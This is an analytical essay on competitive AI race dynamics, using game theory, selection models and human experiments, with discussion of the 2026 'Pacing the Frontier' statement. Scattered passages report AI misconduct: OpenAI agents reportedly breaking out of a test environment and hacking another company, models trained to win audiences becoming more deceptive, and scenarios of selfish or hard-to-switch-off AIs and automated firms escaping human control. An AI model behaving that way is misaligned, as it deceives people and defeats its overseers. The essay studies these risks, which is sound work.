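The common rule would cut research on new capabilities from 50 percent of computing power to 0.06 percent. A rule that delayed the end by at most 12 months would leave the risk at 47 percent. If only one lab cut its research to 0.06 percent, its rivals would cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would fall to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. A voluntary pledge would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. For a similar reason, Gan expects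 the White House Accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

In Gan's model, however, each lab chooses one level of research for the whole period, so labs can't restrain each other by threatening to race later. The results show what a binding rule could achieve, but not that labs would need one if they could watch and respond to each other. Openness might even make the rule unnecessary, because if every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and each would choose the slower pace out of self-interest. In practice, labs would publish late and keep some work private, and what they did publish would help foreign rivals.

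All these figures come from assumed scenarios. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from a 25 percent risk at full speed, the common rule reduces that risk to 3.8 percent, and the contest's share of the gap, averaged over both orders of removal, falls from 65 to 44 percent.

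## Believed and actual payoffs

A lab chooses according to the payoffs it believes it faces, and it may be wrong about them. Two labs can therefore race even when the actual payoffs would let both be careful. In the two-lab game before AI, where being fast alone pays only 2.5, lab A might go fast because of any of these mistakes:

- A is wrong about its own payoffs. It thinks being fast alone would pay 4, perhaps because it overestimates how long customers stay with whoever comes first.
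- A is wrong about lab B's payoffs. It knows that being fast alone would pay A itself 2.5, but thinks it would pay B 4. It therefore expects B to be fast in any case, and goes fast in self-defence.
- A is wrong about what B will do. It knows both labs' payoffs, but expects B to be fast when B actually plans to be careful.

Labs can also be wrong about each other's beliefs. Suppose A knows B's payoffs but thinks B is mistaken about A's. A then expects B to go fast in self-defence, so A goes fast too. Both labs can understand the payoffs and still race, because each doubts that the other understands them. To rule this out, the payoffs have to be *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

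### How much trust is enough

Suppose A thinks B will be careful with probability p. Being careful is then worth pR + (1 − p)S to A, and being fast is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Being careful is better when p(R − T) is more than (1 − p)(P − S), which means that p has to be above

p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

R − T is how much better A does by being careful if B is careful, and P − S is how much better A does by being fast if B is fast. Before AI these are 0.5 and 2, so p* is 2/2.5, or 0.8. A lab that is only 70 percent sure that its rival will be careful can expect 2.1 from being careful and 2.35 from being fast, so it chooses to be fast.

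AI can therefore end restraint before it creates a prisoner's dilemma. If T rises from 2.5 to 2.9, the game is still a stag hunt, but p* rises to 0.95, so two labs that are each 90 percent sure the other will hold back will now race. Once T passes 3, a lab does better by racing even if it is certain the other will hold back.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield start from the same comparison and derive five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate. One is trust, which is p, and the other four are the payoffs. The table shows how much a half-point change in each payoff lowers the trust a lab needs.

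| Factor | Change in the two-lab game | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | 0.80 |
| Shared upside | R rises from 3 to 3.5 | 0.67 |
| Low exposure | S rises from 0 to 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Low advantage | T falls from 2.5 to 2 | 0.67 |
| Shared downside | P falls from 2 to 1.5 | 0.75 |

Changing R or T has more effect here because the gap between them is only half a point to begin with, so another half point doubles it. (A footnote in the paper reverses the effects of exposure and advantage, but the main text has them right.)

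The factors also affect one another. If B can see that A now has more to gain from being careful, B has more reason to trust A, and A then has more reason to trust B. Distrust can build up in the same way. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield note that games like chicken are an exception, because trusting the other side to be careful gives an actor less reason to be careful itself. In the earlier example of chicken, a lab does better to be fast once it is more than 11/12 sure that its rival will be careful.

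The three authors define a collective action problem partly by what companies expect of each other. Two labs with the payoffs from before AI therefore have one if each is 70 percent sure that the other will cooperate, but not if each is 90 percent sure. The authors add that some of these problems exist only because companies misjudge the payoffs, and that correcting the mistake solves them.

### Why a mistake can last

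People usually discover their mistakes when events turn out differently from what they expected. Suppose the two labs play every year, and T is 2.5 but both believe it is 4. Both go fast, and each gets 2, as they expected, because P is 2 in both the real game and the one they believe they are playing. They are wrong only about T, the payoff to a lab that goes fast alone, and they never observe it because both always go fast.

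Drew Fudenberg and David Levine called this kind of situation a *self-confirming equilibrium* in a 1993 article of that name. Each player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs fit everything the player observes, but the beliefs may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. Fudenberg and Levine studied mistakes about how other players would respond, but the idea extends to mistakes about payoffs.

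Lab A could experiment by being careful for a year. It would get 0, as it expected, and learn nothing about T. B would learn that being fast alone yields 2.5 rather than 4. The experiment would leave A worse off by 2 that year, but it may eventually help A, because B would then have a reason to be careful if it expected A to remain so. However, B might also attribute its disappointing year to bad luck.

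A mistake about the other lab's payoffs can last for a different reason. Suppose each lab knows that T is 2.5 for itself but thinks it is 4 for its rival. Both go fast out of fear, but each takes the other's speed as proof of ambition, so neither corrects its mistake.

The political scientist Robert Jervis described a similar process between states in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). A government that arms for defence knows its own motives and assumes that other governments can see them too. If a neighbour responds by arming, the government concludes that the neighbour had nothing to fear and so must be aggressive, and it arms further. Jervis contrasted this spiral with cases in which the neighbour really is aggressive and treats any concession as weakness. The two cases are hard to tell apart from the weapons alone, and they call for opposite responses. A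 can end the race by convincing B that it will be careful if B's T is 2.5, but if B's T is 4, B will take advantage of A's care and A will get 0.

Mistakes can also keep labs careful. If T is really 4 but both labs think it is 2.5, they will both be careful, get 3 each and never find out. Anyone who corrects them may start a race. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield recommend promoting accurate beliefs, but the misconceptions they list all make companies less careful: that companies can safely ignore the risks, that only relative gains matter, and that the companies' interests conflict more than they really do. Correcting a mistake about the value of a lead could instead make companies less careful.

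### Whether a mistaken trap is structural

When both labs wrongly believe that T is 4, their race meets every condition for a structural risk except the one about cause. Read literally, that condition fails because AI has changed only what the labs believe about their payoffs.

That reading seems too strict. The labs would not have raced without AI, and one question Zwetsloot and Dafoe would ask about a technology is whether it makes competition *appear* more winner-take-all. The condition about cause should therefore include changes in believed payoffs. But we should compare outcomes using actual payoffs. Two labs that think haste is harmless might value both being fast at 3.5 when it is actually worth 2. They would not feel trapped and would oppose any rule that slowed them down, but they would still be worse off than if both were careful.

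Some shared mistakes are not traps, because one lab can correct its course alone and benefit. Suppose AI is so dangerous that being careful is best whatever the rival does, but both labs underestimate the danger and race. If A alone learns the truth, it will slow down at once for its own sake. The labs' mistake in this case is an ordinary error, and perhaps a negligent one. In the two-lab game with a mistaken T, by contrast, A gains nothing by acting on the truth alone, because it still expects B to be fast and so gets 2 by being fast and 0 by being careful.

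The remedy therefore requires that both labs learn that T is 2.5, and that each be at least 80 percent sure the other has learned it too and will act on it. Publishing a study of how much first movers really gain would do more good than sending it privately to each lab. A promise to compensate any lab that is careful alone would also reduce the trust the labs need. If this raised S from 0 to 1.5, p* would fall from 0.8 to 0.5, and nobody would have to pay as long as both labs were careful.

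None of this helps if T really is 4. A regulator who doesn't know whether the labs are mistaken could still fine them more than 2 for being fast, which would work whether T is 2.5 or 4, and whichever value the labs believe. Providing information is cheaper and less intrusive, but it requires the regulator to be right about the payoffs.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

Suppose that being fast alone is worth 4 to a lab in money, but its staff dislike endangering people so much that T, the lab's actual payoff from being fast alone, is only 2.5. A rival that thinks companies care only about profit will expect this lab to be fast, and will go fast itself. The lab will then go fast in self-defence, as the rival predicted.

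Askell, Brundage and Hadfield warned that treating companies as driven by profit "can be self-fulfilling", although they mostly did so themselves to study a bad case. This could happen through the rival's distrust, or because people inside the company come to accept the description. If cautious employees then leave and managers who talk about winning get promoted, T could actually rise to 4. By then it would be too late to correct the rival's belief, because it would be true.

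The three authors expected that motives other than profit would rarely make companies less responsible. Krueger is less optimistic. In testimony to Canada's parliament, published by openparliament.ca, Krueger said that developers are motivated by money and by the thought that someone else will build the technology anyway, but added that some want AI to replace humanity. Developers who want that are seeking an outcome most people would consider harmful, so a race among them would not be a structural risk as defined here.

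Krueger also told parliament that most developers wrongly think nobody can stop the race. Krueger argued that it could not continue at anything like its current pace without huge numbers of chips and the energy to run them. If Krueger is right, these developers are mistaken about which outcomes are available, and may think they are already in the best one they can reach.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh applied a similar argument to countries in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They argued that talk of a race is dangerous even if no race is under way, because it makes rivals feel insecure and makes it harder for them to talk and work together. They suggested describing AI as a shared project instead. In the formula, talk of a race lowers p, and also lowers S if people come to see second place as a disaster.

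Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in September 2026 that the United States could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If S, the payoff from holding back when the rival does not, were −20 and the other payoffs were the same as before AI, a country would have to be 98 percent sure that its rival would hold back before it did so itself.

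Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, saw less to lose from restraint. He argued that American companies could slow down by as much as their lead over China, but no more (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). On this view S is not very low for a short slowdown, though it may be for a long one.

A call for restraint can become part of a spiral, because a rival that already expects hostility may take an offer to slow down as an attempt to hold it back. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the idea a "Cold War tactic".

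### What developers say they believe

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing the whole field. By early August there were 1,324 signatories (Willison, 2026), including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

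The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that many of them wanted the option to pause rather than a pause itself.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had also helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that the labs must pace development. Berkowitz reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, all publicly agreed within nine hours.

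Signatories describe different games. GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved the 70 comments that were public on the first day, also under the title *Pacing the Frontier*. In one, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote that by default it is in the interest of each company and country to go as fast as possible, which sounds like a prisoner's dilemma. Chang Sun, also of OpenAI, blamed "fear of what other actors will do", which fits a stag hunt whose players don't trust each other.

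Jeff Klingner of Google expected coordination to become possible once people in China, the United States and the labs saw that the others also wanted to slow down. This would be true in a stag hunt but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought that American labs could coordinate fairly easily and that rivalry with China was the much larger threat. If he is right, the game among American labs may differ from the game between the United States and China.

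Other signatories disagreed about whether pacing was a good idea. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought it might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one.

### Why such statements are weak evidence of payoffs

Taken at face value, the developers' remarks support two claims. Everyone would be better off if all slowed down than if all raced (R > P), and a lab that slowed down alone would do worse than one that raced along with the others (P > S). Both claims are true in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The two games differ in whether R is higher than T, which the developers don't address.

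Axios nevertheless called the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma". So did Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. But Martin explained that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down "without some assurance" that the other won't take advantage. If that assurance would be enough for both to slow down, the game is a stag hunt. Calling it a prisoner's dilemma may do some harm, because labs that think they are in one will expect their rivals to cheat.

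The remarks may also be insincere. Even if T is 4, a lab that goes fast gains by persuading its rival to be careful, because it then gets 4 rather than 2. It would therefore call for restraint just as strongly as a lab that meant to keep its word. A lab that prefers a race to a joint slowdown might endorse a slowdown it never expects to happen, or hope for rules that hurt its competitors more than itself.

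David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, Berkowitz reports. Otherwise, he said, their calls for a slowdown were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit the companies, or an election-season stunt. A refusal wouldn't show that the labs were lying, because in a prisoner's dilemma even labs that sincerely want a joint slowdown will refuse to slow down without enforcement. If both did slow down and stayed slow with nobody forcing them, that would tell us much more than a refusal would.

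Lobbying is better evidence, because companies spend money on it. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, said that technology companies have long paid lobbyists to work against their public positions. Axios reports that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. But a company can oppose one state's rules and still want international ones that also bind its rivals.

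The timing of the calls for restraint is harder to interpret. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that Anthropic had just filed to go public when it argued in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. A warning about how powerful AI is becoming might impress investors, but talk of slowing down can also scare them. Martin notes that AI shares fell after the executives' remarks in September.

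The July statement is also worded so broadly that people with different views could sign it, which limits what we can learn from each signature. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that phrases such as "address emerging risks" could refer either to current security problems or to human extinction. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it, because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures.

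Those who signed may not be typical of their companies, either. thezvi quotes a rough count by Andrew Trask, who divided signatures by each company's employee count on LinkedIn and got 9.8 percent for Anthropic, 3.3 percent for OpenAI and 1.9 percent for Google and DeepMind. Many senior people signed, but companies also answer to investors, who may value speed more than the researchers do.

Actions that require a sacrifice are more convincing than signatures. Altman said that OpenAI had paused model training after its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, and later that it would delay its stock market listing because it had too much safety work to do. These decisions suggest that OpenAI takes the danger seriously, which would lower both T and P, but they don't show whether T is now below R.

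Labs can also reassure one another by sharing information. In November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's record of *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on this measure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December by publishing Anthropic's record (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Askell, Brundage and Hadfield had recommended this kind of exchange in 2019. If two rivals share information gradually, neither has much to gain by stopping at any stage.

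Loss gives only partial reassurance, though, because it doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A lab could make a lot of progress in that stage without any change in its loss. Sharing more detailed information could help rivals go faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up research inside the company. METR published its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. Rivals therefore still have to guess how fast Anthropic is moving or trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of that evidence.

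## Selection without deliberate choice

The labs in the models so far go fast because they expect, rightly or wrongly, to gain by it. An industry can also become fast without any developer changing its mind. Suppose ten developers are careful on principle, and two others are fast because their founders like to work that way. If the fast ones earn more, investors give them more money, the fast ones hire the careful developers' best staff, and new companies copy their methods. After some years, nearly every developer is fast.

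This is an example of *selection dynamics*, in which strategies that do better spread and those that do worse disappear, whether or not anyone reasons about them. Selection can lead to the same bad outcome as reasoning, but the remedies differ. A lab that races because it misjudges its rivals may slow down once someone corrects the mistake. If careful labs are disappearing because they earn less, better information won't save them, and persuading another lab to be careful may only cause it to disappear too.

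### The replicator equation

Let x be the share of developers that are careful, and suppose each developer plays the two-lab game with random rivals. Each rival is then careful with probability x, so a developer's expected payoffs are the same as those of a lab with that much trust in its rival. In the *replicator equation*, the standard model of selection, a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to the gap between its payoff and the population's average. With two strategies, this means that

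dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (careful payoff − fast payoff).

The term x(1 − x) is zero when everyone does the same thing, because a strategy that nobody uses can't spread. With the payoffs from before AI, the difference in the last bracket is 2.5x − 2, which is zero when x is 0.8. This is the same as the level of trust a lab needs before it will be careful. If 70 percent are careful and the unit of time is a year, the careful share at first falls by about five percentage points a year and keeps falling towards zero. If 90 percent are careful, the share rises towards 100 percent.

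Selection doesn't necessarily raise the average payoff. When just under 80 percent of developers are careful, the average payoff is 2.4. As careful developers disappear, it falls to about 1.8 before recovering to 2.

After AI, the payoff to careful developers minus the payoff to fast ones is x − 2, which is always negative, so a single fast developer among a hundred is now enough to start the decline. Fast developers earn more than careful ones throughout, but the average payoff falls from 3 to 2.

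### Noise and small populations

The replicator equation describes a very large population in which nobody makes mistakes. Real developers are few, and they may copy a rival that was merely lucky. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, use a rule that allows for this. From time to time, a player compares itself with a random other player and copies that player's strategy with probability

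1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is how much more the other player earns and β measures how closely imitation follows success. When β is 0, the player might as well toss a coin. When β is 1 and the other player earns 0.25 more, the probability is 56 percent. Very occasionally, a player also tries a different strategy for no reason.

Suppose ten developers with the payoffs from before AI follow this rule, with β at 1. If all are careful and one switches to being fast, the whole group ends up fast 22 percent of the time. If all are fast and one switches to being careful, the whole group ends up careful about once in 22,000 tries. In the long run the group is therefore all fast almost 5,000 times as often as it is all careful, although both are equilibria and everyone would be better off if all were careful. If β is 0.1, so that imitation is close to random, the group is all careful about 30 percent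 of the time.

Noise leads the group towards the *risk-dominant* strategy, the one that does better against a rival who is equally likely to be careful or fast. Here that strategy is being fast, which is worth 2.25 against such a rival, compared with 1.5 for being careful. How long a careful industry can last also depends on the size of the group. Among 100 developers, being fast spreads from a single developer to the whole group only about once in 1,600 tries, because about 20 developers have to be fast before being fast does better than being careful.

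### A race in which players copy success

Han and colleagues use this rule to study a race between two developers, which takes W rounds if both take safety precautions. Precautions cost c per round, and a player who ignores them moves s times as fast. In each round the players share an income, b, in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first wins a prize, B. A player who is always unsafe loses everything in a disaster with probability p. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start out safe and then copy their rival's last move.

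In a short race, the prize matters much more than the income along the way. Suppose an unsafe player is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, and two safe players who split the prize each get 1 per round. Two unsafe players finish in two thirds of the time, so each gets 1.5(1 − p) per round. An unsafe player with a safe rival wins the whole prize and gets 3(1 − p), while the rival gets almost nothing.

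| Chance of disaster | Which strategy spreads | Which pays more if both players use it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe | Safe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

In general, the boundaries are at 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). The players end up worse off than they could be only in the middle range, so Han and colleagues recommend making them safer only there. Players who copy their rival's last move don't change these boundaries, because the rival is already ahead by the time they respond. With five players, the middle range extends from 33 to 94 percent, because it is more likely that at least one of them is unsafe and wins.

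The middle range contains two games. At a 50 percent chance of disaster, T is 1.5, R is 1, P is 0.75 and S is about 0, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 67 percent, T is lower than R and the game is a stag hunt. Two players who trusted each other could then both stay safe, but unsafe play is risk-dominant until the chance of disaster reaches 78 percent, so it spreads.

When the chance of disaster is below 33 percent, unsafe play is better for both racers because they get the prize sooner. It may not be better for society, because the payoffs leave out everyone else. The basic model also assumes that a disaster harms only the unsafe player. When Han and colleagues let the disaster take some or all of the safe rival's earnings too, the boundaries for short races stayed the same. This is only weakly reassuring, because a safe player who is losing to an unsafe one has almost nothing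 left to lose in this model. A real catastrophe could harm a careful developer far beyond the loss of its earnings from the race.

In a very long race, the income in each round matters more than the prize, and players can earn less by being too cautious. Suppose b is 4, c is 1, the chance of disaster is 10 percent, and customers discover unsafe work 60 percent of the time and then refuse to buy the product. Two safe players earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe players earn 1.15 each. But a safe player with an unsafe rival earns 2.04, because it often gets the whole market, while the rival earns only 0.86. Being safe is now the dominant strategy, yet both would earn more if both were unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking, which again follows only if nobody outside the race gets hurt.

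Their case for encouraging risk is weaker when nobody monitors the players. By their formulas, players who copy a rival's last move can then displace unsafe players when the chance of disaster is between 25 and 50 percent, even though two unsafe players would earn more than two safe ones. But in the payoff table, a player who has copied an unsafe rival bears no risk of disaster. If that player bore the same risk as the rival, there would be no such range.

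### When some developers have more influence

Every player in that model is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places up to about a thousand players on networks, where they compete with and copy only their neighbours. The results hardly changed on a grid, where all players have the same number of neighbours. They changed a lot on networks where most players have few links and a few *hubs* have very many. In short races on these networks, unsafe play became much less common in the range where it harms the players.

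A likely reason is that neighbours copy a hub's behaviour, which then changes the hub's own earnings. An unsafe hub does well until its neighbours copy it, and then earns only what unsafe players earn from each other, while a safe hub earns more as its neighbours become safe. The effect depends on adding up each player's earnings from all its links, which makes hubs the most successful players and the ones others copy. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each player's earnings by its number of links, the benefit almost disappeared.

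They also made some of the best-connected players permanently safe. In short races, this led many other players to play safe. In long races, one such player at the largest hub was usually enough to make everyone play safe, even when unsafe play would have given higher payoffs. A large lab's commitment to safety might therefore influence many smaller developers. But the links in this model never change, whereas a real lab that became less competitive might lose the customers and partners that made it a hub.

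### Selection among AIs, companies and states

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies natural selection to AI systems themselves. It uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AIs can meet all three without reproducing, because developers modify earlier models, reuse their training data and imitate products that sell.

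It is harder to show that selection leads to harm. Hendrycks expects the AIs that spread to be selfish, meaning that they spread their own traits at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. One company might tell its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI only not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it may earn more, and other companies may copy it. An AI that is inconvenient to switch off is also more likely to stay in use. Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety, citing the move from chess programs with rules that people could inspect to neural networks that are much harder to understand. This example shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that their systems became more selfish.

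*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion. It argues that animals had to compete for resources, but people keep the AIs that are useful to them, so selection should produce systems that flatter their users rather than dominate them. Hendrycks also expects flattery, since an AI can spread by merely seeming useful. If users understand what an AI does and can easily replace it, the most useful AI will probably spread. That is less likely when an AI's owner profits from harming other people, or when nobody can remove the AI without serious loss.

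In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes processes that continue whoever takes part in them. An everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. In Critch's main AI story, companies that let software manage them outperform those that don't. The automated companies trade more and more with each other until people can no longer control them, and eventually they use up resources that humans need to survive. Critch varies whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first and whether banks fall behind or automate too, but the outcome is the same in each version.

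Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, commented as tkgilbert that roles and market structure explain such outcomes better than the choices of particular firms. Competition can explain Zwetsloot and Dafoe's point that changing one person's behaviour would hardly change the risk, because other companies take the customers of any company that slows down. Critch's stories illustrate the idea but don't test it, because Critch wrote every ending. A company could compete as hard as its rivals and still spend its profits on what its owners value, so concern for people disappears only if it costs a company enough to affect whether it survives.

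In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies that keep people in charge of decisions to lose to companies that leave those decisions to AI, partly because human oversight is slow. They expect similar pressure on states. In their view, people's usefulness has so far limited the damage that competition can do. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and an ideology that ruins its followers eventually runs out of them. If AI can do the work, fight the wars and spread the ideas, then companies, states and ideologies can thrive while people do badly. Oil-rich states already depend less on taxing their citizens, and so have less reason to listen to them.

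Attempts to protect people may only move the problem. If a government taxes AI companies and supports everyone with the money, people come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted AI progress while people gradually lose influence. Selection for automated companies would weaken if progress stalled before AI could replace most human work.

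### Training language models to win

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training AI to win customers, votes and attention makes it less honest. They had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about the news. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or news stories, a model wrote competing messages, and another AI model played an audience of 20 people who chose between them. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the winning messages. In one version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

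A third AI model then checked messages about 1,024 new items for deception, meaning misrepresentation in sales and disinformation in the other tasks. These are the results when training included the comments:

| Model and task | Wins against the original model | Deceptive messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
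| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

(The abstract reports larger contrasts, but some of them combine a gain from one training run with a harm from another.)

Deception became more common in five of the six cases. The clearest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, one of which raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80. In sales, Llama's increase in deception was no larger than the differences between repeated checks of the same messages, and its social media posts became more accurate. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by traits such as age and income instead of life stories, disinformation in elections didn't increase on average.

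The gains in persuasion carried over from simulated customers to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons. But Llama trained with the comments won only 50.5 percent of its sales contests against Llama trained without them. Two sellers who both train their models might therefore sell about as much as before, with slightly less honest pitches.

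This training is a kind of selection, because messages vary and the winning ones shape the next version of the model. But it took place within one model at a time, and no company went out of business. El and Zou also compared the trained models with the originals rather than with models trained on randomly chosen messages, so it is unclear how much of the change came from choosing winners.

### What selection explains and what it requires

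Every stable resting point of the replicator equation is a Nash equilibrium, so selection and reasoning often lead to the same outcome. They differ mainly in what counts as a payoff. When a lab reasons, its payoff includes everything it cares about, while selection depends only on what helps a strategy survive and spread, such as money and staff. In the earlier example, the staff's scruples lowered a lab's T from 4, its value in money, to 2.5. Two such labs can both stay careful if they trust each other. Under selection T is still 4, so the careful labs begin to lose ground once a less scrupulous rival enters the market.

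Fear of a catastrophe may not help careful labs either. A lab that runs a 3 percent annual risk of disaster grows as fast as if there were no risk, until the disaster happens. Han and colleagues subtract the average loss from each player's success, which makes sense if disasters are common enough for others to learn from them. If the first disaster destroys everyone, careful labs never benefit from having been careful.

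Selection can also cycle indefinitely instead of settling at an equilibrium. Suppose some developers spend a little money checking on their rivals, and are careful only with rivals who are careful too. Enough of them can displace the fast developers. Checking then becomes a waste of money, so developers who are careful without checking spread, and fast ones can return to exploit them.

Selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in survival, and a handful of leading labs may not provide enough of any of them. Five labs can try only a few approaches at once. A new chief executive or a new law can change a lab's approach overnight, so its past care may be weak evidence of its future care. A lab with a rich parent company can lose money for years and survive. If the race lasts only a few years, fast labs may not have time to replace careful ones.

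Yet small numbers can also make selection more dangerous, because a lab can get ahead by hurting its rivals more than itself. Suppose each of four labs plays the pre-AI game with the other three. If all are careful, each earns 3 on average. If one goes fast, it earns only 2.5, so a lab that reasons about its own payoff will stay careful. But the three careful labs now earn 2, because each gets nothing from its game with the fast one. Investors who back the most successful lab will back the fast one, and the other labs may copy it. A single fast lab can get ahead this way when there are up to six labs. With more than seven, it earns less than the careful ones.

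The conditions for selection are easier to meet among the thousands of companies that use AI and the products they build with it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's argument, predicts "an ecosystem of competing AIs" that people may find hard to control. But if most of those products run on models from the same few labs, they vary less than products built on separate models would, and a lab can change thousands of them with one update. Their safety would then depend largely on the labs' choices.

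## Experiments with people and language models

In an experiment, researchers can set a game's payoffs and watch what people choose. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han did this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, with a task based on Han's earlier race model. They recruited 471 people online and matched them in pairs, and 340 of them finished.

### A race for two pounds

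Participants played in pairs, each running a company that raced against the other's. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They learned each other's choice only afterwards. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew which would be the last.

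The player who had moved further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who were level split the prize. Players also earned a few points each round, with more for unsafe development. But a player who won or tied after being unsafe in every round had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing all their points from the race, depending on the version. Being unsafe in only half the rounds halved that chance, and players who lost the race faced no such risk.

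Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected that people's willingness to take risks, which they measured beforehand with a choice between six gambles, would predict unsafe play. The results supported neither prediction. Domingos and Han added the 10 percent version after seeing how people behaved in the first two versions.

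The table gives a player's expected points over the whole race and the share of people's choices that were unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

At 10 percent, two players who are always unsafe do slightly better than two who are always safe, so their race is not Pareto-inferior to joint safety. At 60 percent, each unsafe player gets less than half of what they would have got if both had always been safe.

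If each player had to be either always safe or always unsafe, both players being safe and both being unsafe would each be an equilibrium whenever the maximum risk was between 51.5 and 92.1 percent. The 60 and 90 percent versions are therefore both stag hunts, but this may not explain why people behaved alike in them, because the two versions require very different amounts of trust. By the formula for p*, a player in the 60 percent version should be safe only if they are at least 68 percent sure that the rival will be, compared with 3 percent in the 90 percent version.

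People could also switch between safe and unsafe play during the race, which changes the equilibria. A player who is safe for four rounds and unsafe from the fifth will finish at least half a step ahead of a rival who is still safe in the fifth, whatever the rival does after that. The risk depends on the share of unsafe rounds, so it is still low if the race ends soon after the switch. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, this player can expect at least 64 points, compared with 59 if both stay safe. Both players staying safe is therefore not an equilibrium in any of the three versions.

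Constant unsafe play is an equilibrium at 10 and 60 percent, but not at 90. At 90 percent, a player whose rival is always unsafe does better to play safe once and lose, because the loser keeps about 17 points, while matching the rival leads to a tie worth only 7 on average. Sixty percent is therefore the only one of the three levels where constant unsafe play is an equilibrium and also leaves both players worse off than joint safety.

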